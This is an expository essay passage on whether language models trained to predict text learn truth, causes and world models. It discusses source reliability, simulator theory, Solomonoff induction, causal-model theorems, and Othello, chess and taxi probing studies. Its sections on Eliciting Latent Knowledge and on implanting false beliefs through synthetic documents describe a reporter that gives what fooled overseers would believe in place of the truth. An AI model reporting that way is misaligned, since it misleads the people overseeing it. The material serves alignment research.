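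Sources also vary in quality, and a learner can sometimes work out which are better without ever seeing the truth. Let r₁ be the chance that source 1 is right, and let e₁ = 2r₁ − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If both answers are equally common and two sources make independent errors, they agree with a probability of (1 + e₁e₂)/2. Suppose source 1 agrees with each of two other sources 66% of the time, and these two agree with each other 58% of the time. Then:

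e₁e₂ = 0.32, e₁e₃ = 0.32 and e₂e₃ = 0.16

e₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64

So e₁ is 0.8, which means that source 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. But e₁ = −0.8 also solves the equations, and would mean that source 1 is wrong 90% of the time and the others 70%. The answers look the same either way, so a learner needs further evidence or an assumption to conclude that the sources are mostly right.

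### When the sources share an error

The four-source calculation assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, but real sources often copy each other or learn from the same textbook. Suppose instead that all four repeat a single original that has a 70% chance of being right. When three of them agree, the chance that they are right is still 70%, but the fourth is certain to agree with them. The table also includes a case where the sources are equally likely to be independent or copied.

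| How the sources arise | Chance that three agreeing sources are right | Chance that the fourth agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.927 | 0.671 |
| Either way, with equal chances | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| All copied from one original | 0.700 | 1.000 |

The best forecast of what a source will say understates the probability that the claim is true if the sources are independent, and overstates it if they copy the same original. A learner that inferred reliability from agreement would conclude that the copied sources were always right. The latent variable that best predicts the copies is what the original says, and the training loss does not favor a variable that represents the truth unless the truth also affects something else in the data.

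In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule.

The score was the model's probability for the correct solution, divided by its total probability for the correct solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the training data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. The second score rises to 49.3% if we count only problems whose solutions have the same length, so when the errors followed a false rule, the models had almost no preference between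 correct and wrong solutions.

The best predictor of this text would score exactly 50%, so the loss treats the score of 59.0% as a mistake. The preference for correct solutions must come from the learner's inductive bias or from incomplete training. The smaller models did not show this preference, though Krestnikov thinks the measure is biased against them.

Random errors also make models look truthful. The correct solution to a problem is always the same, while the wrong ones vary, with an average of 12 possibilities per problem. If a model gives the correct solution half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly over 12 wrong ones, each wrong one gets about 4%. The correct solution is then more likely than any single wrong one, so the model's most likely answer is always right, even though the model has only matched the record. A shared error removes this advantage because all the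 wrong copies are the same.

This is a preprint by one author about small models and artificial text, and not all of its results fit a simple rule. In a further test, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution lost to the truth, 44.4% to 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. But in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn which error would accompany each problem. On the whole, these models filtered out errors that were hard to predict and kept many of those that were easy to predict.

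### Predicting what a camera will show

A sensor's record can also differ from the facts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat an advanced predictor as a model of the world together with a model of the "camera" that observes it, meaning any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera includes how people write things on the internet and how developers collect the text, filter it and split it into tokens.

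A good predictor of camera footage needs to represent things the camera doesn't show, because they may affect the footage later. It also needs to represent how the camera works, because the footage is all it has to predict. The authors expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, which matter less for predicting the next token. They present this picture as plausible for large models but also list alternatives, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb.

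*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a camera watching a diamond in a vault. The diamond might stay there, or a thief might take it and put a screen in front of the camera so that the footage looks the same. A predictor may have different internal states for the two outcomes, but its predicted footage will be identical. If people use that footage to choose between plans, they can't tell a plan that protects the diamond from one that only keeps the picture unchanged.

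Prompts have the same limitation. Hubinger and colleagues explain that we can only ask a predictor what would follow if certain observations appeared in its data, not what would follow if certain facts were true. If a prompt begins with "The following answer is correct", the model predicts what comes after those words in documents like its training text. Some of those documents will be textbooks, and others advertisements for miracle cures. Adding the web address of a trusted newspaper may help, but Hubinger and colleagues note that the address is only another observation, which somebody could have faked.

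### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal states. According to the paper, this training might produce a reporter that translates those states into a true answer, or one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

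People supply the answers that the training data needs. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong because the footage is misleading, and that each reporter always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99. In those 100 cases, the truthful reporter has a loss of 4.61 nats and the one that copies people's answers has a loss of 0.01. Their losses are equal in all other cases, so the truthful reporter's average loss over the whole dataset is 0.046 nats higher, and training would favour the reporter that copies people's mistakes.

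If the developers keep only the cases where they are sure that people are right, they remove the cases where the footage fools people, which are the only ones where the two reporters differ. Both reporters then give the same answers on all the remaining data and have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. This is a gap in the support, like the missing winter days.

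Developers could partly avoid this problem by staging thefts that fool the people who label the footage, and labelling that footage correctly themselves. This would penalise a reporter that imitates those people, but it might not penalise one that imitates the better-informed developers, who could still miss a method of tampering that nobody has thought of. The argument shows that low loss on such labels isn't enough to tell which reporter training produced, though not that training will produce the wrong one.

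### Training on documents that assert falsehoods

Experiments can show whether a false record changes only what a model outputs or also how it represents the facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model already trained to follow instructions. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

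Training on the false claims affected the model's output on tasks well outside the training documents. After the training on cakes, the model could use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment also changed. For most claims, its answers continued to reflect the falsehood when a second model argued against it over four turns, or when the instructions warned that the model had recently learned something false. Longer reasoning hardly helped. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often used the claim but stopped when challenged.

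The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it. Training often failed to fully implant claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training on documents about this law, the model used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Earlier learning therefore provides some protection against a false record, mainly where the falsehood conflicts with a lot of other knowledge.

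Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. On the implanted topics, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false. This does not by itself show that the model's representation of the world had changed, because the probe gave similar results when the false claim was only in the prompt, and the model soon abandoned those prompted claims under pressure.

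A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and searched for any single direction in the activations that separated truth from falsehood. The search exposed most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. The separation might reflect quirks of the artificial documents, which used unusually many words expressing surprise, rather than disbelief.

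The researchers also added a notice to the top of every document, explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. The training loss did not require this result, because a model could predict the marked documents well by expecting the falsehood only after such a notice. The fine-tuning data mostly did not cover unmarked questions on the same subject, so the falsehoods spread to unmarked text because of how the network generalises.

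A model seems to distinguish the two situations better when its training covers both. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They also included documents with true facts in the tag, and ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag. To predict this mixture well, a model has to treat whatever is in the tag as true and otherwise behave as before.

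The model learned to do this with facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on a new false fact without mentioning the tag was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. The model was also more likely to give up a false fact under pressure than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

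Sutradhar and Roger then used a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. When the original model read a false fact in the tag, the tool produced words such as "false" and "incorrect". For the trained model, these words were almost absent, much as they were for true facts. The trained model could still distinguish real people, places and things from invented ones nearly as well as the original, whereas models trained on a single false fact without a tag lost much of this ability. This may be because the tag let the network predict the false documents without changing what it had learned about the rest of the world.

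These experiments used short periods of extra training in which almost every document on a subject agreed. Pretraining data is much larger and usually contains contradictory accounts, so it may produce false beliefs less easily. But on obscure subjects, the only accounts available may well agree, and may all be wrong.

### Learning which sources to trust

Where accounts conflict, a model could learn more from the more reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using nicknames for famous people. In the first stage of training, definitions stated which nickname belonged to whom, and each began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, such as what the person did for a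 living, while those with the second never did.

In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new nicknames, and these were correct in both groups. It later answered questions about the new people better if their definitions began with the string that had been reliable before. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two kinds of definition differently, since the stage contained no questions and the training losses on both kinds were almost identical. The difference arose because the first stage had changed how the model learned from new text.

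The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it does not depend on what a model has learned from ordinary text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage makes updates on reliable definitions improve the answers to related questions too. They found some evidence of this but have no conclusive explanation. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with definitions that began with an entirely new string than with those that began with the reliable string, which doesn't fit the idea of trust very well. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

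Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic text and didn't find one. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model absorbed the false claims equally well in each case. The two results are compatible because the strings in the first experiment perfectly predicted which definitions would help with other training examples, while nothing in the second experiment's training rewarded attention to who was making a claim. Models may therefore learn to use markers of quality only when the markers are clear and consistent, such as labels that separate claims from facts during training.

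Even when a model uses such markers well, it learns only which sources agree with the rest of its data. In the nickname experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with the training questions, and the researchers could have built the same experiment around questions with false answers. They warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could support one another in this way and make an inaccurate source look reliable.

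### How much does the gap matter in practice?

The control questions in TruthfulQA lend some support to Jozdien's view, in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, that the gap between text and the world is probably a minor problem. On these ordinary questions, which most writers get right, the largest models of 2021 were mostly truthful, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The questions about myths were chosen to be difficult, so the low scores on them don't measure how often imitation causes errors in normal use. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the most likely answer can be correct even if half of the record is wrong.

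The evidence is less favourable when people share a mistake. Jozdien compared alignment research to mathematics, but Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct mathematics over most false rules that were consistent. Those models were tiny and had no way to check their work, so stronger systems may do better. In much of mathematics, a model or a person can verify a proof without relying on what others have written. Questions about history or the long-term effects of a drug are harder to check, and the record may be almost all the evidence a model has about them.

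The inventive prompts that Jozdien suggested can help a model continue the text of a careful expert instead of a careless one, which is useful if the experts are right. The prompts can't draw out the truth if every kind of writer in the training data makes the same mistake, because the mistake is then the best prediction in every context. A capable model might still infer the truth from other evidence and represent it internally, but as with the diamond, that wouldn't change the text it predicts.

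## Does accurate prediction favour a model of the causes behind the data?

People often argue that accurate prediction favours a model of the causes behind the data, provided the data is varied enough. Janus made a version of this argument in the post that introduced simulator theory. A learner with enough records of what followed every possible starting point could predict by counting how often each outcome occurred. But if the outcomes obey laws, the laws hold the same information in much less space. Janus expected that a model that learned such laws would apply them to situations that no document describes.

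An admirer of the post extended the argument from text to the world. People write down many measurements, such as timestamps, log files and experimental results, and a model can't predict these well without some grasp of what people were measuring. The writer conceded that all human text might fit many possible universes besides ours.

### From a table to a map

Suppose a training corpus often states the distance between two cities and mentions 1,000 cities in all, which form 499,500 pairs. A program could store a distance for every pair, or it could store each city's latitude and longitude and calculate the distances. The second method takes only 2,000 numbers and a formula.

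The argument then runs as follows:

1. Varied data is cheaper to predict from common rules than from a table of cases.
2. A learner that prefers compact solutions will find the rules.
3. The rules also apply to cases the learner has never seen.

On the training distribution, the loss can strongly favour the map over the table even without a preference for short programs. Suppose that each new sentence picks a pair of cities at random, and that the corpus has covered a tenth of the pairs so far. The table then has no entry for the pair in 90% of new sentences, and the program has to guess. If writers round to the nearest 10 km, there are about 2,000 possible distances, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. The table's average loss is therefore about 6.8 nats, while the map's is close to zero.

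Training may not find the map, however. After a sentence giving the distance between Lima and Oslo, an update might store only that distance, or it might shift the network's position for Lima and so change its predictions for all 999 pairs that include Lima. Both changes lower the loss on that sentence, so the argument's second step depends on inductive bias.

In the third step, the loss rewards the map for pairs that will turn up in the corpus sooner or later. But some pairs may have no chance of appearing, and the loss does not depend on the model's answers for those pairs or for anything else outside the support. A program that used the map for all other pairs and answered "zero" for these would do equally well. But it would need an extra clause, so a learner biased toward compact solutions would avoid it.

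The first step also fails when the facts have no pattern. No formula for producing a list of people's birthdays is shorter than the list itself, so Kalai and colleagues could use birthdays as facts that a model has to memorise.

Even a compact rule that predicts perfectly can leave questions about the world open. For example, distances between cities are the same on a globe and on its mirror image, so a learner trained only on distances can't tell which of two cities lies further east. It also needs some text that mentions directions.

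### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff gave the preference for compact rules a mathematical form. His ideal predictor averages the forecasts of every process whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, giving some processes more weight than others. Each process starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so a process with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Processes that predict well gain weight as data comes in.

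Let μ be the process that really generates the data, and let M(x) be the probability that the average gives to a sequence x. Since μ is one of the processes in the average:

M(x) ≥ 2^−K × μ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K ln 2

The left side is the predictor's total log loss, and −ln μ(x) is the total loss of a forecaster who knew the true process. The difference, the total excess loss, is therefore at most K ln 2, however long the sequence is. If the true process has a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693 nats. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives this bound in expectation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's own version, which limits the total squared error to K ln 2 plus a constant. The two bounds are closely related because total squared error never exceeds total excess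 log loss in nats, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes.

The guarantee assumes only that some computable process generates the data, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes as a very weak assumption. But it applies only to data from that process. Each history counts in proportion to its probability under μ, so:

(probability of a history) × (expected excess loss after it) ≤ K ln 2

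For a 1,000-bit process and a history with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the predictor could still lose up to 693 million nats afterwards. If the history has no chance of occurring, the loss has no limit.

μ is also the process behind the record, so on the log from the faulty rain gauge, Solomonoff's predictor would converge on 63%. The bound concerns only the forecasts, so it doesn't require the programs with the most weight to contain separate parts for the weather and the gauge.

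The bound may also be too loose to matter until the predictor has seen a very large amount of data. If the shortest program for human text had a trillion bits, the bound would allow a total excess of 693 billion nats, which still averages 0.07 nats per token over ten trillion tokens. Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to compute exactly, so a real network can at best approximate it.

### When a rule costs more than it saves

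With limited data, a preference for compact rules can also work against accuracy. The minimum description length principle makes the trade-off explicit. It selects the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data:

Total length = bits to state the rule + bits to encode the data with its help

The second term is the rule's log loss on the data, in bits. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, a model whose parameters take more bits to state must save at least as many bits on the data, or the principle will not select it.

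Take the rare east-wind days again, with a 0.9 chance of rain instead of the usual 0.7. A short program forecasts 0.7 every day. Adding an exception for east winds costs 40 bits and saves, on each east-wind day:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168 bits

If there is one such day in 10,000, including the exception would save about 17 bits over a million days. That is fewer bits than it takes to state the exception, so the most compact description would leave it out even though it is true. Over ten million days the exception would save 168 bits, and the most compact description would include it.

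A cause that explains both common and rare cases can escape this problem. Suppose a model of moist sea air takes 500 bits to state but improves the forecast by an average of 0.01 bits a day. Over a million days, it saves 10,000 bits. If the same air also explains the rain that comes with rare east winds, the model gets those days right without needing any more bits. A preference for compactness therefore helps with rare situations that share causes with common ones, but hurts with isolated exceptions.

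How many bits a rule takes depends on the language used to state it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, which could make the choice between hypotheses arbitrary. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a code suited to the model itself, in which a hypothesis is simple if a large volume of parameter settings expresses it to within a small error, because its parameters then need less precision. This is a sensible measure of what a network learns easily, but the true causes may not be simple by it. A map of 1,000 cities might be simple in this code, but so might a cruder rule that puts every city in a country at the same point.

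Data can also be encoded without stating the model's parameters. A learner predicts each example before training on it, and its losses add up to the length of the message. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* discusses this method, called prequential coding. A language model that reads its corpus once does much the same thing, so if it works out the map behind the distances early, its loss is lower on every later distance. This rewards fast learners. Gradient updates don't choose between learners, but developers do when they compare network designs by loss, which probably favours designs that find common rules quickly.

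### Correlation and cause

A rule can compress the data without describing what causes what. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 15% of dry ones. Then people carry umbrellas on 60% of days, and it rains on 90% of those days and on 15% of the rest. A learner with only this data could model rain as the cause of people carrying umbrellas, or people carrying umbrellas as the cause of rain. Both models give the same probability to every combination of rain and umbrellas, so they have the same log loss on any amount of such data.

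The two explanations make different predictions if somebody intervenes. If a city hands everyone an umbrella every day, the chance of rain stays at 0.6 under the first explanation and rises to 0.9 under the second. If the first is true, a learner that believes the second has an excess loss of 0.31 nats per day.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to cope with enough interventions must have learned which variables cause which. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem makes these assumptions:

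- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by setting it to a constant or reversing it.
- The agent receives a description of the intervention, so it doesn't have to work out what changed.
- Its decision doesn't affect the situation that determines its reward. Classification and forecasting fit this description if nobody acts on the forecast.
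- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.

In almost all environments of this kind, an observer could use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences the reward. The exceptions are finely tuned cases where a variable's effects cancel out.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified version, an agent bets on whether it will rain. With probability q the city hands out umbrellas, and otherwise something prevents rain. The agent knows q but can't see the weather. If r is the chance of rain after the city hands out umbrellas, the overall chance is q × r, so the agent does best to bet on rain once q exceeds 0.5/r. An agent that switches at q = 0.83 is acting as if r were 0.6, and one that switches at 0.56 is acting as if r were 0.9. An observer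 can therefore tell from the bets alone whether umbrellas affect the rain.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. To assess them without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

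Low log loss on one fixed distribution doesn't satisfy the first assumption, because it measures performance without any intervention. Richens and Everitt point out that even with enough data to learn exactly how often features and labels occur together, a supervised learner generally can't tell which causes which. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data lacks the information needed to identify that model. Unlabelled data from a changed environment could sometimes provide that information. For example, if somebody seeded the clouds and more people began carrying umbrellas, that would be evidence that rain leads to umbrellas.

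Language models are better placed than the umbrella learner because people write about interventions. A drug trial report describes what happened after doctors gave the drug to randomly chosen patients, so learning the drug's effects helps a model predict the report. But training rewards a model only for learning the effects of interventions that people have tried and described often enough to affect the loss, while the theorem requires low regret under all interventions.

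### Agents that can pursue many goals

A later theorem varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

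An observer can then estimate the chance P that a given action leads from one state to another. The method offers the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and watches which it tries. Since a competent agent picks the likelier way, its choices reveal how P compares with known quantities. The error of the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives:

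| Longest sequence of goals | Maximum error when P is 50% | Maximum error when P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0047 |

The theorem again guarantees little about rare events. An agent that can carry out 100-step goals might treat a 1% event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, since the permitted error is larger than 1%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that agents with limited skill need to learn only the more common transitions.

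They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The paper proves that agents with only immediate goals are different, because a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal and yet reveal nothing about a transition probability. This result doesn't show that next-token predictors can do without world models, because the one-step agent outputs only an action, whereas a language model outputs transition probabilities that can be read directly. But these are the probabilities of moving from one piece of text to a slightly longer one. The theorem doesn't establish whether the model has also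 learned the transitions of the world that the text describes.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. It can plan for any goal if it knows how each action changes the state. If two parts of the state change together, the agent doesn't need to know which affects the other unless somebody intervenes on one of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. This makes the result more realistic, but it still covers only agents that succeed at many goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that both earlier theorems are also restricted to agents that are told their task or environment, an input the observer varies to recover the world model. An agent that has to work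 out its situation from experience must instead keep the relevant information in memory.

These theorems show that an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. They also distinguish their result from the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that can control a system must contain a model of it. That theorem shows only that the controller follows a fixed policy, which might be to do the same thing in every state.

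### Is a language model a simulator?

Janus described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as things it simulates. Several critics thought this went too far, or at least misled readers about what happens inside a network.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, saw no reason to think that log loss would lead a network to imitate, step by step, the process that produced its training text. A network that perfectly simulated the Earth, including the people who wrote its training data, could achieve the lowest possible loss, but this would take far more computing power than any model has. Habryka thought that models answer arithmetic or geography questions mostly by ordinary problem-solving, as an actor does when working out how to play a scene. He also complained that readers had used the post to predict that models could never outperform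 people, or that larger models would be safe because they would merely be more faithful simulations.

Yudkowsky (2023) made a related objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's language models). Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 10,403 followed by 101 and 103. The page's author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the next numbers, and no known method makes this practical on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if models trained on this task ended up thinking as people do.

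The example also shows a weakness in the compression argument. A program that picks two primes and prints their product, then the primes themselves, is short, so Solomonoff's predictor would give it a high weight. But using it to forecast the factors takes an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computation for each forecast, while a network performs a limited number of steps per token. A cause that is simple to describe can therefore be useless to a real model, which will then do better with a rule of thumb, such as that large primes never end in an even digit.

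Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had described the training task, and that the title's claim about what the models are doesn't follow from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same distinction, arguing that if we can call an AI a next-token predictor, we can call people, at the same level of description, predictors of what they will sense next. Neither label describes how the system works inside, and nor does "simulator".

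*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* raises more specific difficulties. One is that a good predictor spreads its probability over several versions of events. Its author gave a model the start of a news story in which the American senator John McCain was seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a probability of about 90% to the story being from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. But it could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, so its forecast had to average over many possible authors.

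The other difficulty is that a model can predict well and generate badly. If a model is adjusted to give 1% probability at every position to a new token that never occurs in the training text, its loss rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, it has a 99.996% chance of producing the new token at least once. Its own output then lies outside the support of the training distribution, so what it generates next has no effect on its training loss.

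This proves that such a model could exist, but gives no evidence that training would produce one. A switch that waits for a special token makes the program longer without improving any prediction, so a preference for compactness counts against it. Ordinary errors may have a similar but milder effect. The author notes that long samples from language models often get stuck in repetition, but is not confident that this is why.

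### What the dispute leaves of the argument

Defenders of simulator theory replied that the critics had misread it. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. On their reading, the growing text is the simulation, and the model corresponds to the laws of physics. They use "simulator" to describe this loop, without claiming anything about how the network calculates each set of probabilities. One defender, replying to *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, added that the simulation had always covered a range of possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information.

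This reply answers most of the objections but makes the theory less informative. The claim that a better predictor generates more realistic text follows largely from the use of a proper scoring rule. A commenter on the same post also observed that the simulation's "state" is the entire text so far, so the next step may depend on anything in it. The laws of physics are short partly because the present state is enough to predict what follows. If the state includes the whole history, any process fits the description, so the description gives no reason to expect short laws.

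The critics did not dispute the central idea of the compression argument. Yudkowsky approvingly cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causes that produced it. The McCain example works only because the model inferred what kind of newspaper the text came from, which it couldn't observe. But the critics rejected the idea that a model must handle the causes of a text the way the world or the author does.

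The loss rewards a model for inferring a cause, but only if the cause affects the training text often enough and the network can do the necessary computation. City locations meet both conditions, large prime factors fail the second, and an isolated exception for east winds may fail the first. Whether a network then learns the cause or a substitute that takes less computation depends on its inductive bias. Researchers can't work out which it learns from the mathematics of the loss, so they have to examine the network or test it on cases where the two lead to different predictions.

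## What do trained models do when tested outside their training distribution?

If researchers know exactly what process produced a model's training data, they can check how much of that process the model has learned. They usually do this with small models of board games, street maps or simulated orbits. Such a study can produce three different findings:

- Researchers can decode a fact about the process, such as where the pieces are on a board, from the network's activations. They normally do this with a probe.
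- The network uses that information. To find out, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes to match.
- The model still does well in conditions that its training data rarely or never contained.

A study can establish one of these without the others. The moves in a game determine where every piece is, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board position from a network that had stored only the moves. A network could also rely on a representation of the board that is accurate in ordinary games but wrong in unusual ones.

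### Board games, taxi routes and hidden states

The best-known experiment, in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), uses Othello. Players of this game take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network, OthelloGPT, is a transformer, like most language models. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has 25 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

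A probe could recover the whole board from the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when Li and colleagues edited a piece on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The researchers also removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data, and performance stayed high. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this to rule out that the network was recalling games it had seen.

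These probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the board state themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, could recover the board state if it labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

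One reason a network represents the whole board, even though it only has to predict the next move, is that what it computes at one move can also help it predict later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" OthelloGPT, trained so that its computation at each move serves only to predict the next one. This model represented the board much less well, but its training was also less stable and its predictions were worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

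Evidence from chess is less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each and looked for legal sequences of moves that would provoke an illegal reply. The model always played Black. For a model trained on 10 million random games, the results depended heavily on how White chose its moves:

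| How White chose its moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model thought most likely | 17% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

These rates are for whole games, so they are compatible with good accuracy on individual moves. Over 75 turns, an error rate of 1.5% per turn produces an illegal move in about two thirds of games. The model in the middle row had trained on random moves, so that row doesn't test unfamiliar play. The bottom row is a worst case, because White could read the model's probabilities before choosing each move.

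Balogh and Jelasity also tried training the network to encode the board explicitly while predicting moves. The worst-case failure rate hardly changed, at 98%. They conclude that in most of their models, the decoded board plays no causal role in the choice of move. They also cite earlier work that found OthelloGPT's world model to be fragmented. However, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) lists several studies in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

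A larger chess model, with 270 million parameters, did better on a different kind of test. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that the model consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training data. It was weaker than search-based chess programs at a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The two chess results are compatible, since a model can handle most strange positions and still fail in the ones an opponent picks to defeat it.

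Vafa, Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on the turns taxis took through New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers forced detours, the models often failed to reach the destination. A model can wrongly connect two streets without losing much accuracy if few taxis pass that way, as with the rare east-wind days.

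In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would have a belief state, which is a set of probabilities, one for each hidden state. The researchers could decode these belief states linearly from the activations, even in a case where different belief states led to the same forecast for the next token. This is good evidence that training on next tokens can lead a network to represent more than it needs to predict the next token. But the test sequences came from the same processes as the training data, so the study provides little evidence about new conditions.

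### A probe for how a model learns new tasks

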